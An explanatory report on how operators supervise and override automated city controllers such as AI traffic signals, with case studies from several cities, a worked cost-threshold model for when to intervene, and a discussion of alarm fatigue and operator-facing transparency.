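# Human Oversight of Automated City Systems: What Operators Need to See to Judge and Override an AI Controller

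## Automated controllers in cities and the operators who supervise them

Human oversight of automated city systems means that people watch the software running a city's equipment and change or stop what it does when it goes wrong. Such software now sets traffic signals, heats buildings and balances parts of the electricity supply. A *controller* is software that reads sensors and sets equipment such as signals, valves or switches without a person approving each change. The *operator* is the person on duty who supervises it. An operator makes an *intervention*, or override, by changing, pausing or replacing a controller's decision. During a pause, the system runs in a *fallback state*, a simpler mode that engineers have tested beforehand.

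Traffic signals have run automatically for decades, so supervising them is not new. The newer difficulty is that some controllers follow rules nobody wrote down. An engineer can read a signal timetable on one sheet of paper, but a printout of a trained neural network would not explain its decisions. How much this matters depends on what the controller decides and how often, as a single junction can show.

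### One junction

At a junction with traffic signals, each permitted path, such as straight on from the north or left from the east, is a *movement*. Engineers group movements that do not conflict into a *phase* and give them green together. *The Real Deal* (Chen, Fang and Sadeh, 2022), a review of learned signal control, describes the job as dividing green time between phases so that the road network does well on some measure, such as the number of vehicles it passes. National Academies Press' *Signal Timing Manual* defines the length of a *cycle* as "the duration of a complete sequence of phases". Conflicting phases are separated by a yellow and usually a brief period when every approach has red. Each green has a minimum length, the *minimum green*, which gives waiting drivers time to react and move off. *Detectors* register vehicles, often with wire loops under the asphalt and increasingly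 with cameras or radar.

Fixed-time control does not use detectors. The US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) calls this pre-timed operation, in which every green, yellow and red has a preset length, so the sequence and the cycle never vary. However, FHWA notes that most such signals store several plans for different periods of the day, each with its own cycle length, split of the green, and offset (the lag between one junction's green and its neighbour's).

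Vehicle-actuated control adds a few rules for when a green ends. Suppose the minimum green is 8 seconds, the extension is 3 seconds and the maximum is 40 seconds. If a lone car gets 8 seconds of green and nothing follows within 3 seconds, the signal moves to the next phase that has a vehicle waiting, which engineers call a gap-out. A steady stream of cars would keep extending the green, but a vehicle arriving on the side street starts the 40-second clock, and the green ends when the clock runs out, however heavy the stream. Engineers call this a max-out. In the basic form that FHWA describes, an operator who wonders why a green ended therefore has two possible explanations to consider.

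Adaptive control replaces the fixed rules with prediction and optimisation. The software estimates upcoming traffic, searches possible timings and picks the one that scores best on a measure such as total delay. The two-answer explanation no longer applies, but at least the measure is written down.

### A controller trained by reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is one way of building an adaptive controller. Nobody programs the timings. The software tries actions, receives a score for each, and over many trials settles on the actions that score well. It has four parts:

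- The *observation* is a list of numbers describing the junction. Chen and colleagues cite a systematic review of the field in which queue length was the commonest ingredient (38 per cent), well ahead of the current phase (11 per cent).
- The *action* is a signalling decision. In 62 per cent of the reviewed work the controller picks the next phase and how long it lasts; in 32 per cent it adjusts the cycle.
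- The *reward* is the score after each action. Queue length served in 30 per cent of cases, vehicle delay in 13 per cent, and throughput in only 4.
- The *policy* is the rule, often a neural network, that turns an observation into an action. This is what training produces.

A policy that grabbed the best immediate reward every time would do badly, because clearing one queue now can create another later. The usual remedy is to score each action by its long-run value, which the literature writes as Q:

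Q(s, a) = Σ Pr(s′ | s, a) × [ r(s, a, s′) + γ × max Q(s′, a′) ]

The present state of the junction is s, the action is a, and the reward is r. The sum runs over every possible next state s′, weighted by its probability, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. The best policy picks the action with the highest Q.

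A made-up example shows how γ affects the controller's decisions. The north–south road has a green light, and one car arrives on it every five seconds and drives straight through. Six cars wait on the east–west road. The reward at each five-second step is minus the number of cars waiting. If the controller keeps the green, six cars wait at every step. If it switches, the lights are yellow and then all red for the first step, and seven cars wait. After that, east–west clears two cars a step while north–south gains one, so the count falls to six, then five, then four. With γ at 0, the controller compares −6 with −7 and keeps the green at every step. With γ at 0.9, over four steps, keeping the green scores about −20.6 and switching about −19.4, so it switches. Five seconds after that correct decision, an operator would see seven cars waiting instead of six.

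If the reward is also based only on vehicle queues, training takes no account of pedestrians waiting at the kerb. Chen and colleagues list the neglect of road users other than cars as one of four obstacles to using such controllers on real streets. Another is faulty detection, because the standard mathematics assumes that the controller observes the whole state of the junction, and this is false when a detector fails. Training also mostly takes place in a traffic simulator, and no simulator matches the road exactly.

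In February 2022, *Clever AI-controlled traffic lights trialled* (Mahoney, 2022) reported a trial in the small German town of Lemgo of traffic signals controlled by deep reinforcement learning, the form that uses neural networks. The claimed gain of 10 to 15 per cent in traffic flow came from computer simulations. Chen and colleagues wrote that July that, to their knowledge, no signal controller using reinforcement learning had ever been deployed, although the Lemgo trial had already begun.

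### The same structure in heating and electricity

A heating controller uses data on temperatures, weather and occupancy to adjust setpoints and valves, keeping people comfortable with as little energy as possible. *Software Engineering for AI-driven Building Operation* (Zech, Hammes and colleagues, 2026) describes a project that uses reinforcement learning to run heating, ventilation and lighting in a university building where people come and go irregularly and sensors cover only part of the space. Early versions that looked promising in simulation did worse in the real building than the team expected. Heating responds much more slowly than traffic at a junction. Walls and floors store heat, so the effect of an action appears late and is mixed with the effects of sunshine and open doors. Dangerous failures are rare because stored heat and safety interlocks limit the harm from mistakes, but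 wasted energy can't be recovered and rapid switching wears out equipment.

Load shedding means deliberately cutting off some electricity customers to keep the rest supplied. When demand exceeds generation, the frequency of the alternating current falls. If it falls too far, power stations disconnect to protect themselves, which makes the shortage worse. The controller monitors frequency and opens switches on particular lines to restore the balance while cutting off as few people as possible. Like an actuated signal, the traditional version follows preset rules, with relays dropping fixed blocks of customers as the frequency passes set thresholds. A learned version would choose the blocks itself. Decisions must be made much faster here, and Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, list load balancing within milliseconds and the prevention of cascading failures as tasks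 for which people are physically too slow.

### Who supervises, and what they can do

Traffic engineers write the timing plans and set the limits, usually well in advance, and control-room staff respond to problems as they arise. In North Carolina, the City of Raleigh's *Traffic Signal System Management* describes about 220 city cameras and more than 130 state cameras that staff use to spot problems and adjust timings. Signal technicians, with senior ones covering seven zones, take turns on call after hours, so at night the first person to deal with a malfunctioning signal may be a technician in the field. In buildings, facility managers supervise the controller. They are legally responsible for safety and comfort, as Zech and colleagues point out, and have to explain failures to tenants or regulators. They can also switch the controller off entirely, and will do so if they distrust it.

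Traffic staff can intervene in a few ways. They can load a different timing plan, hold a phase (keep one green running, for instance while a crowd leaves a stadium), or take the controller out of service and put the junction into a fallback state such as a fixed-time plan. Signals can also enter a fallback state without an operator. North Carolina's transport department began modifying its signals in 2024 so that a fault turns them to flashing red in every direction, according to Caldwell Journal's *NCDOT Changing Flash Mode for Traffic Signals* (2024). Drivers then treat the junction as an all-way stop.

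Operators are most useful when something unusual happens. Intertraffic's *Why traffic management will always need humans*, an opinion piece from a trade-show organiser, gives the examples of a burst water main that floods a key junction during the school run and a power failure that takes out dozens of signals at once. The piece has no data to support it, but the examples are reasonable because neither event is likely to appear often in the traffic data used to train a controller.

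### Three modes of oversight

The modes differ in how a person is involved in decisions. Sharma and Pursiainen use the names now common in the field. With a *human in the loop*, the operator approves each action before it happens. With a *human on the loop*, the controller acts by itself while the operator supervises and can interrupt it. With the *human out of the loop*, nobody is routinely involved, and safety depends on preset limits and fallback mechanisms. Sharma and Pursiainen add a strategic role, *human in command*, for the people who set a controller's goals and limits.

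They recommend human approval for high-consequence steps such as restoring service after a failure, human supervision for steady operation, and full automation for work that is low-risk or too fast for people. They base this scheme on argument and earlier literature, not trials, but simple arithmetic supports much of it for traffic signals. A junction that decides every five seconds makes 17,280 decisions a day, and sixty such junctions make 720 a minute, which is too many for any control room to approve one by one.

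Supervision suits traffic signals better, but an operator can't realistically interrupt a single strange green, because it is over by the time they have noticed it and thought about it. They can interrupt a pattern, such as a side street that has waited through several cycles or a queue that keeps growing back into the junction behind. The workable arrangement for signals therefore has three layers. Each green stays within hard limits, such as the minimum green, and nobody reviews it individually. An operator supervises the controller's behaviour over minutes and can stop it. Engineers approve changes to plans and limits, which come slowly enough for a person to read them. Sharma and Pursiainen allow for this arrangement when they write that a system may need several modes at once.

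### AI signal control in 2026

In the news, "AI traffic lights" can mean software that changes the lights or software that writes reports for engineers, and the human role is different in each case.

Software has controlled the signals at 62 junctions in Beijing's Chaoyang district since June, according to Beijing Daily's *“AI交警”上岗北京朝阳62个路口，朝阳路等灯次数少了一半* (2026), whose headline calls it an "AI traffic officer". The supplier, Qianfang Technology, describes five linked programs that coordinate, diagnose, optimise, control and evaluate. The diagnosis program checks for more than 30 kinds of event, such as congestion or a queue spilling back, the optimisation program writes a new timing plan, and the control program applies it to the signals. Police officers used to watch the bottlenecks at rush hour and adjust signals by hand. Now the software runs a round of checks every 15 to 20 minutes. Beijing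 Daily reports that delay fell by an average of more than 15 per cent at the main junctions and that stops fell by 25.2 per cent on main roads. It attributes these figures to "monitoring" but does not describe the method. The headline's claim that stops fell by half applies only to one road outside peak hours.

The article mentions guidance from the city's traffic authorities, but not who may stop the software or how. *“AI交警”上岗，提升通行效率也是治堵良策* (2026), a commentary published in The Beijing News the next day, argued that the system needs a thorough plan for manual takeover when equipment or networks fail. Neither paper reports whether Chaoyang has such a plan.

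Another Beijing system, in Haidian district, covers 19 junctions. Beijing Daily's *北京19个路口上线AI红绿灯，拥堵指数下降约19%* (2026) reports that it generates about 200 timing plans within 50 seconds and lengthens a green by 1 to 15 seconds when the junction is congested. In one area of 13 junctions, speeds reportedly rose by about 21 per cent and a congestion index fell by about 19 per cent. The article does not mention an operator. It compares the system with signals that keep one timing around the clock, which is a weak baseline because most fixed-time signals have several plans and actuated signals have long extended their greens with demand. Neither Beijing article mentions reinforcement learning, so it is unclear how closely these controllers resemble the one described above.

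Shanghai's system is larger, and the role people play in it is easier to identify. People's Daily Online's *上海でAIが1200か所以上の交差点の渋滞緩和に貢献* (2026), drawing on the state news agency Xinhua, reports that the system covers more than 1,200 junctions and that average speeds have risen 4.1 per cent at junctions, 14.3 per cent on 15 key road sections and 12 per cent in five core areas. Its one detailed example is a junction by Changhai Hospital, where the software traced the jam to cars queueing on the road for a full hospital car park. The traffic authority then changed the control of 20 surrounding junctions, and speeds rose 13.2 per cent although traffic had grown by 14.9 per cent. Elsewhere, the article describes AI controlling signals within milliseconds but does not mention anyone supervising it.

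North Carolina's engineers use AI software from Flow Labs to help them improve traffic signal timings. Smart Cities Dive's *North Carolina installs 2,500 AI-based traffic signals* explains that the software analyses data from connected vehicles and shows engineers how junctions are performing, but that the state does not use it for real-time traffic management. Flow Labs' chief executive, Jatish Patel, however, told StateScoop that this was the country's largest installation of "real-time" traffic management software. Both accounts can be true if the software analyses live data but does not control the signals in real time. The company's release, published by Dubey (2025) as *Flow Labs Deploys AI-Powered Traffic Signal Software Across 2,500 North Carolina Intersections*, suggests this is the case, as it promises visibility, prioritisation and performance reporting. Google's Green Light similarly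 suggests timings to city engineers.

Australia is testing both systems that alert operators and systems that adjust signals themselves. *Smart technology trial to save commuters time and money*, from South Australia's Department for Infrastructure and Transport, lists projects including one that detects crashes on roadside cameras and alerts control-centre operators, and another that gives queues more green time. The more ambitious trial is planned for one junction in Petrie, Queensland. City of Moreton Bay's *Green light for Australia-first pilot of AI-powered traffic signalling* announced in July 2026 that a controller would be installed there later that year. It will handle each movement separately instead of working through fixed phases, and will shorten the all-red interval when the junction is empty, "while maintaining safe margins". Information Age's *AI powered traffic lights to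 free up congested roads* describes this as a major change from systems in which people monitor traffic and adjust timings from a central facility, and reports the supplier's claim that waits can fall by more than 10 per cent. The council's announcement covers hardware, sensors and expected benefits, but does not mention operators.

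## When an operator should intervene

An operator who is able to stop a controller still has to decide when to do it. "When it behaves badly" is too loose a test, because a controller can go wrong in separate ways that call for different evidence and different repairs. Three questions separate them:

- Is the controller, with its sensors, working as designed?
- Do today's conditions fall within those its designers built it for?
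- Is its objective what the city wants?

One "no" is enough to make the controller's behaviour undesirable, and each answer can be "no" while the other two are "yes".

### A broken detector and unfamiliar traffic

Google's Green Light, which suggests signal timings to cities, flagged junctions in Boston where cars seemed to wait too long. Jascha Franklin-Hodge, the city's former Chief of Streets, writes in the Eno Center for Transportation's *Giving Boston the Green Light* that in some cases the cause turned out to be a broken vehicle detector or a wrongly configured signal plan. If a detector on a side street sticks in the "on" position, for example, an actuated signal will give that street a green in every cycle, even when it is empty. Traffic that day may be ordinary, and serving waiting cars is a sensible aim, so the operator would answer "no" only to the question about design. The operator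 can load a fixed-time plan, which needs no detectors, and send a technician.

A controller can also encounter traffic it was not trained to handle. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) compared a learned controller with well-tuned actuated control at one junction and found that the learned controller reduced delay by 11 to 31 per cent, depending on the movement. A version trained on a single pattern of origins and destinations coped with similar patterns but did worse when the pattern changed substantially, even though nothing had broken and the objective was the same. Researchers call this mismatch distribution shift, and *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) counts it among the main obstacles to putting learned signal control on real streets.

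More varied training helps. In the same robustness study, a controller trained on several patterns beat actuated control even under very unfamiliar demand. Pei, Borger and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Intelligent Traffic Control*, retrained controllers for a nine-junction grid modelled on central Athens on the traffic mixtures they estimated the controllers would handle worst, which shortened queues by up to 51 per cent. However, training covers only the variations that somebody thought to include. An operator can't tell whether a closed bridge has pushed traffic outside that range unless someone has told them the range.

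### Green Light in Manchester and Seattle

A wrong objective is harder to notice because the equipment works, traffic is normal, and the controller's own score may be improving. The clearest traffic example comes from software that only gives advice.

Green Light infers a junction's existing timings from Google Maps data on where cars slow down and stop. It then suggests small changes, such as moving a few seconds of red from one approach to another. City engineers decide whether to make each change and, according to Google's *Green Light* page, receive an impact report two weeks after making it. Scientific American's *Can Google Make Stoplights Smarter?* reports that the system optimises one variable, the number of times personal vehicles stop at lights. Matheus Vervloet, a product manager at Google Research, told the magazine that the company chose test junctions to avoid complications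 such as bus lanes, trams and busy pedestrian crossings.

Transport for Greater Manchester runs about 2,400 sets of signals for ten councils. The agency told Scientific American that its engineers often ignored Green Light's suggestions because they had deliberately set many signals to favour buses or to keep commuters out of residential areas. Road Safety GB's *Our aim is to make the network run as efficiently and sustainably* (2023) adds pedestrian priority to these aims. For example, a signal might hold cars back at the entrance to a residential street so that drivers choose the main road. Those stops look like waste in the Maps data. Removing them would make cars stop less, but it would also undo the city's policy.

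Manchester accepted some of the system's recommendations, and changes at one junction brought an average improvement of 9 per cent in the morning peak and 18 per cent in the afternoon peak. Google's *Project Green Light's work to reduce urban emissions using AI* quotes the agency's David Atkin as saying the system "identified opportunities where we previously had no visibility".

The Seattle case is less clear. Seattle Department of Transportation's *We're reducing emissions by optimizing signal timing in partnership with Google* lists two retimed junctions on 15th Avenue Northwest in Ballard and one in Greenwood, and GeekWire reports that the Ballard adjustments were 10 seconds. Mariam Ali, a department spokesperson, told Scientific American that results had been positive but that engineers had reversed one change because it "did not result in a net benefit", which is the only reason on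 record. The change may have reduced car stops but made things worse for someone else, or it may have failed to reduce them. Only the first would be a fault in the objective.

Seattle explained a different reversal more fully, and it involved no AI. The department had changed the signal sequence at a junction in West Seattle to reduce overall delay. West Seattle Blog (2023) reported that the department restored the old sequence almost half a year later, after learning from the local bus operator that buses ran more reliably that way. Evidently, people can also choose too narrow a measure when they set signals themselves.

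Manchester's engineers could protect their bus routes because Green Light's changes needed their approval. A controller with the same objective and direct control of the signals would have made the changes itself, and an operator watching a chart of car stops would have seen a steady improvement. Overriding one decision wouldn't fix the problem, since the controller would do the same thing at the next opportunity. The operator can pause the controller, but the people who set its goals have to change them.

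### The intervention threshold

Operators rarely know for certain that something is wrong. They have a suspicion of some strength, and they need to know how strong it must be before they act. Call the controller faulty if any of the three answers is "no" and the fallback state would serve the city better. Let p be the probability of a fault, B the saving from overriding a faulty controller, and C the cost of overriding a sound one. The expected gain from overriding is

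p × B − (1 − p) × C

and this is positive when

p > C / (B + C).

Doctors have the same rule for deciding whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) trace it to Pauker and Kassirer in *The threshold model revisited*. They write the threshold as 1/(1 + B/H), where H is the harm of treating a healthy person. The two formulas are identical when C replaces H.

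In an invented traffic example, an operator decides whether to override the controller at one junction for a quarter of an hour, because a single green light passes too quickly to judge. Overriding a faulty controller saves 40 vehicle-hours of delay, or five minutes for each of 480 drivers. Overriding a sound one adds 10 vehicle-hours, because the fixed-time plan that replaces it is less efficient. Overriding therefore reduces expected delay when the probability that the controller is faulty exceeds 10/(10 + 40), or 0.20. At exactly that probability, four out of five overrides would be mistaken on average, but the delay they add would equal the delay saved by the fifth.

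Suppose that the controller is faulty in 1 per cent of quarter-hours. An automatic alert catches 90 per cent of the faults, but it also fires in 5 per cent of the quarter-hours when the controller is sound. In 10,000 quarter-hours, the alert fires in 90 of the 100 that are faulty and 495 of the 9,900 that are not. Only 90 of the 585 alerts are real, so the probability of a fault after an alert is about 0.15. This is fifteen times the probability without the alert's information, but it is still too low to justify overriding every time, because the operator would lose an average of 2.3 vehicle-hours per alert.

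A display that shows the queues reported by the detectors next to those visible on camera would help the operator decide whether to act on an alert. Suppose the two measurements disagree in 80 per cent of faulty quarter-hours and 20 per cent of sound ones. Among the 585 alerts, they would then disagree in 72 of the real ones and 99 of the false ones. When they disagree, the probability of a fault is 72/171, or about 0.42, and overriding saves about 11 vehicle-hours on average. When they agree, the probability falls to about 0.04 and the operator should leave the controller alone. Checking after every alert, and overriding only on disagreement, saves 1,890 vehicle-hours over the whole period. This is about 3.2 per check, so the checks are worth making unless each one loses more than that.

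The same calculation is quicker in odds. With these losses and this fault rate, intervening is justified only if the evidence is at least about 25 times as likely with a fault as without one (99 × 10/40). The alert alone is 18 times as likely. The alert and the display together are 72 times as likely (18 × 4) if their errors are independent. If the alert also works by comparing detectors with cameras, the display adds little new evidence.

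So information helps an operator only if it would look different when the controller is wrong. For example, a panel might read "phase 2 chosen: highest expected value". A controller that always picks the action with the highest Q would produce that message at every green, including those it gives to an empty road because of a stuck detector. The message is equally likely with or without a fault, so the probability stays at 0.15 however good the panel looks. This applies to displays of the controller's goals, its state, its reasons and the results it expects. Whether a display helps also depends on the kind of fault. A chart of car stops may reveal a broken detector, but it would look just as good if the controller were holding up buses. To detect that, the operator needs to see how late the buses are.

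### Misses and false alarms

Designers could also make the alert stricter, so that it fires less often, but it would then miss more faults. Signal detection theory describes this trade. A judgement about whether a fault is present can end in a *hit* (a fault, correctly reported), a *miss*, a *false alarm* or a *correct rejection*. Readings from faulty and sound controllers overlap, so no cut-off separates them perfectly. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, gives the standard measure of how well a detector tells the two apart:

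d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

H is the hit rate, FA is the false-alarm rate, and z converts each rate into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations. The alert in the example has a d′ of about 2.9. Moving its cut-off changes both rates but not d′. The table shows three cut-offs for this alert over 10,000 quarter-hours with 100 faults, assuming the readings follow bell curves.

| Cut-off | Faults caught | Faults missed | False alarms | Probability of a fault after an alert | Vehicle-hours saved by overriding at every alert |
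|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 98 | 2 | 1,980 | 0.05 | −15,900 |
| As in the example | 90 | 10 | 495 | 0.15 | −1,350 |
| Strict | 73 | 27 | 99 | 0.42 | +1,900 |

The strict alert alone does about as well as the original alert followed by a check of the display, and it takes less of the operator's time, but it misses 27 faults. If a missed fault could cause a crash and not just a queue, B would be far larger, and a more lenient cut-off would be right.

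People have cut-offs as well. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) distinguishes an overseer's *sensitivity*, which is how well they can tell errors from correct outputs, from their *response bias*, which is how readily they report an error on given evidence. An operator whose manager reprimanded them for an unnecessary override will probably wait longer next time, but they won't be any better at recognising errors. The paper also applies this distinction to unfair outputs, where someone must first choose a standard of fairness. Similarly, a traffic operator can't detect a wrong objective, such as one that gives buses too little priority, unless the city has decided how much priority buses should have.

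Adding a person doesn't always improve detection. In Zhou's simulated baggage checks, students worked with an automated aid that was right 90 per cent of the time. When the aid gave graded warnings, the students' average sensitivity (d′) was 1.87, against 2.56 for the aid alone. With a simple danger-or-safe alarm, they did slightly better than the aid alone. Only six students were tested at that level of reliability, so the result is only a reason for caution.

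False alarms also affect how people respond to the next alert. In a control room with sixty junctions, the alert in the example would fire about 337 times a day, or about once every four minutes, and about 285 of those alerts would be false. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) pointed out that even a good warning device in a car will mostly give false warnings, because collisions are rare.

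*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports four laboratory experiments, with 256 participants, on how people respond to alarms. In the first, 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant and could not check whether an alarm was true. When only 10 per cent of alarms were true, students ended up responding to about 16 per cent of them. In the groups where half the alarms or fewer were true, 16 of 35 students ignored more than 90 per cent of alarms. This is called the "cry-wolf" effect. The students gained two points for a correct response and lost two for a wrong one, so responding was the better choice only when an alarm was more likely to be true than false. Ignoring alarms that were true 10 per cent of the time was therefore the best policy available to them, not negligence.

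In the second experiment, participants could check an alarm against the underlying data before responding, and the cry-wolf effect was much smaller. It stayed small when checking took more effort, although a heavier workload from other tasks did affect the result. These results come from a simulated chemical plant, so the percentages may not carry over to a traffic control room. The comparison still supports the conclusion from the arithmetic above that an alert too weak to justify an override can be well worth checking, provided the operator has informative data to check it against.

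### Limits of the threshold

The fault rate is the least certain number in the example. If it were 1.4 per cent instead of 1 per cent, an alert alone would raise the probability of a fault to just over 0.20, enough to justify an override if the operator had no other information. Checking the display first would still save far more time, about 3,050 vehicle-hours over the 10,000 quarter-hours, compared with about 110 for overriding at every alert. If the fault rate were 0.1 per cent, the alert and the display together would raise the probability only to 0.07, which is not enough to justify an override. An operator with a newly installed controller can't tell which rate applies, because the faults haven't happened yet.

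Boston's use of Green Light gives a rough idea of how often signal changes disappoint. The city acted on the system's advice at more than a quarter of its 900 signalised junctions and cut delay there by an average of 13 per cent. It reversed the changes at about a third of those locations, even though engineers had reviewed all the advice before using it. Some of the reversed changes did no harm and merely failed to help, so this share is not a fault rate for a running controller, but it suggests that 1 per cent could be optimistic.

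Operators also risk counting the same evidence twice. If they call the controller faulty whenever queues are long, the queue determines both the probability of a fault and the expected benefit of fixing it. Djulbegovic and colleagues show that the classic threshold doesn't apply to diseases that doctors define by the same outcome the treatment should prevent. A traffic operator needs some sign of a fault other than the delay, such as the disagreement between detectors and cameras. Long queues may just mean that a concert has finished, and the fixed-time plan could then make them worse.

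The formula counts every vehicle-hour equally, no matter whose it is. Suppose the 10 vehicle-hours lost by overriding a sound controller consist of eight for cars and two for buses. If each car carries 1.5 people, each bus carries 30, and the whole saving goes to cars, B becomes 60 person-hours and C becomes 72. The threshold rises from 0.20 to 0.55, and a probability of 0.42 no longer justifies an override. Djulbegovic and colleagues allow for this by weighting harms according to the decision-maker's values, but in a city, choosing that weight is a political decision.

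Some of the people made worse off may not appear in the data. Franklin-Hodge, writing for the Eno Center for Transportation, warns that an improvement at one junction can move the queue to another with less room for it. In the opinion piece *Are AI-driven cities optimizing for the wrong outcomes?*, Vlasova, Gonzalez Jimenez and Haidar argue that urban optimisation may favour districts with higher demand or better data. They don't measure the effect, but the mechanism is plausible, because a street with few detectors adds little to the measured total delay, however long its residents wait.

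B also shrinks while the operator investigates. If half the damage is done by the time the display loads, an override can save only 20 vehicle-hours and the threshold rises to 0.33. Once B drops below about 14, a probability of 0.42 no longer justifies an override. Waiting for better evidence is therefore worthwhile only if the probability rises faster than the threshold does. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight, describes monitoring as gathering cues until they justify acting, and notes that a cue arriving shortly before the failure leaves little time to intervene. A control room can save some of that time by working out thresholds in advance and writing them down as numerical triggers.

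Unforeseen faults are the hardest to fit into the model. The alert's 90 per cent hit rate could only come from tests on faults that somebody had imagined. For a new kind of fault, the alert may fire no more often than it does for a sound controller, so the absence of an alert is falsely reassuring. In the example, the chance of a fault during a quarter-hour without an alert is about 0.1 per cent. If the alert can't recognise half of all faults, the true figure is more than five times as high. Evidence of such a fault may come from outside the system, for instance from a bus driver who rings to say that the lights have skipped their turn three times. The operator should take that call seriously, even though no designer will have calculated a likelihood ratio for it.

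## What transparency and explainability mean for an operator

Engineers use "transparent" in two opposite senses. In human factors, the study of how people work with machines, automation is transparent when the operator can see into it. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency in the Operation of Nuclear Plants* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) calls this "seeing-into" and lists what the operator should be able to observe: the automation's responsibilities, capabilities, goals, activities, inner workings, performance and effects. In remote operation and computer networking, a system is transparent when people don't notice it, which the paper calls "seeing-through". For example, someone steering a robot arm from another room feels in direct contact with whatever the arm is holding. A city and its supplier could therefore sign a contract for a "transparent" controller while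 wanting opposite things.

A signal controller can reasonably run some functions without notifying the operator and make others visible. Operators don't need a message every time the equipment enforces a minimum green, because they should not want to overrule it. But they may have to stop the controller that chooses the next phase, so they need to be able to judge its choices. For that purpose, transparency means how much the operator can see of the controller's goals, state, reasons and expected results.

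### During the decision and afterwards

Suppose the controller holds the north–south green for 50 seconds at ten past eight, when 30 is usual. An operator who notices wants to know what the controller is doing and what will happen next, while an engineer reviewing the morning's traffic wants to know why it did so. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) calls the first need "display transparency" and the second "explainability", which it treats as mostly backward-looking. Its committee thinks that in fast work, explanations help later, by improving the operator's *mental model*, or working idea of how the system behaves. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues make the same distinction for power grids, railways and air traffic in *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*. Operators can learn a system's fixed mechanics from explanations, but they must keep updating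 their knowledge of its current state.

Other researchers distinguish the terms by content. In *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?* (Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues, 2025), transparency shows what a system is doing and how it works, while an explanation makes clear why it did that and not something else. A tool that displays its whole neural network is transparent, but an air traffic controller could not understand it. A tool that reports "converging flight paths at 30,000 feet in five minutes" explains its warning without revealing its algorithm. By this definition, a screen listing the Q-value of every phase would be transparent but explain very little.

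The same researchers asked eight licensed air traffic controllers when they would want an explanation of an AI system's advice. All eight wanted one for writing reports, and seven wanted one for justifying a decision to a supervisor. They were less likely to want one when they already agreed with the advice. The evidence is limited to eight people discussing an imaginary scenario, but this finding is worrying because an operator who wrongly agrees with an AI controller would benefit most from an explanation but see little reason to ask for one.

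*Traceability* is the ability to reconstruct after an event what a controller did and why. Skraaning and colleagues separate it from comprehensibility, which lets operators understand and predict automation while it runs. A system can have either without the other. With a log of the detector readings, policy version, limits in force and chosen action, an engineer could replay the long green the next day, but the log would not help the operator at ten past eight. A live display that stores nothing could help the operator at the time, but the engineer could not use it to reconstruct the event later.

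Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, also want people to be able to trace responsibility, which takes a different kind of record. The log might show that the controller counted a bus as one vehicle, but not who at the city approved that.

Each of these people needs different information. Skraaning and colleagues report that the working group drafting P7001, an IEEE standard on transparency, named five audiences: users, safety certifiers, accident investigators, lawyers or expert witnesses, and the wider public. Some cities, including Amsterdam and Helsinki, publish registers of the algorithms they use to inform the public. Residents could learn from a register entry that a controller counts vehicles and not passengers, and object to that, but an operator could learn nothing from it about a green light the controller gave this morning. Publication also gives residents no power over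 the system. *Seeing without knowing*, a critique of transparency as an ideal, challenges the assumption that people who can see a system can also understand and govern it.

### Readable policies and added explanations

When an actuated signal ends a green, the display can read "gap-out", which is the actual cause. The signal's policy is interpretable, meaning a person can follow the rule itself. A neural network has no such rule to display, so engineers have to add a *post hoc* explanation, for example by fitting a simpler model to the network's behaviour or by estimating which inputs influenced it most.

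An operator who reads an added explanation is relying on two pieces of software, the controller and the tool that explains it. The explanation might attribute the long green to a queue when the network had responded to the time of day. Such an explanation could accompany a good decision or make a bad one look sensible. Skraaning and colleagues point out that AI developers originally created these methods for their own use, so there is no reason to assume the results suit a control room.

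They propose a "translucent" box for automation too complex to follow in full. It would give operators a simplified rationale, placing it between a glass box, which operators understand completely, and a black box, which they don't see into at all. A fixed-time plan is already a glass box, while a learned signal controller could at best be translucent. The three researchers had found no worked-out method for designing a translucent box.

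### One long green on three levels

The best-known scheme for deciding what to show an operator comes from the US Army Research Laboratory. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Jessie Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) bases its three levels on research into *situation awareness*, an operator's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what comes next. Level 1 covers the system's goals, current state and proposed actions. Level 2 covers its reasons, including the constraints it considered. Level 3 covers the results it projects and their uncertainty.

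Invented numbers can illustrate the earlier example of the 50-second green. As the usual 30 seconds run out, eight cars are approaching from the north and will arrive within 20 seconds, while five vehicles are waiting on the east–west road. If the green ended now, the eight cars would each wait about 40 seconds for the next one, a total of 320 vehicle-seconds. Holding the green makes the five vehicles wait 20 seconds longer, which adds 100 vehicle-seconds. A controller that minimises vehicle waiting should therefore hold the green.

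| Level | Text on the operator's screen | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Goal and current action | Goal: least total vehicle waiting. North–south green held to 50 s (usual 30 s). 8 vehicles approaching from north, 5 waiting east–west. | Is the objective what the city wants? With a camera: are the sensors working? |
| 2. Reasons | Holding saves 320 vehicle-seconds from the north and costs 100 east–west. Maximum green: 60 s. | Is the controller working as designed? Does it weigh the right things? |
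| 3. Projected results | All 8 vehicles through by end of green. East–west queue grows to 7, then clears. | Once the result is in: is the controller working, and is this traffic it can handle? |
| Uncertainty | Likely range: 6 to 10 vehicles from the north, 6 to 9 in the east–west queue. | Are conditions within those it was built for? |

The uncertainty appears as a range because Chen and colleagues concluded from earlier research that numerical probabilities confuse people. The second row compares holding the green light with ending it on time. *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (2026) recommends this kind of contrast for a supervisor who must approve a ship's evasive route or take over steering.

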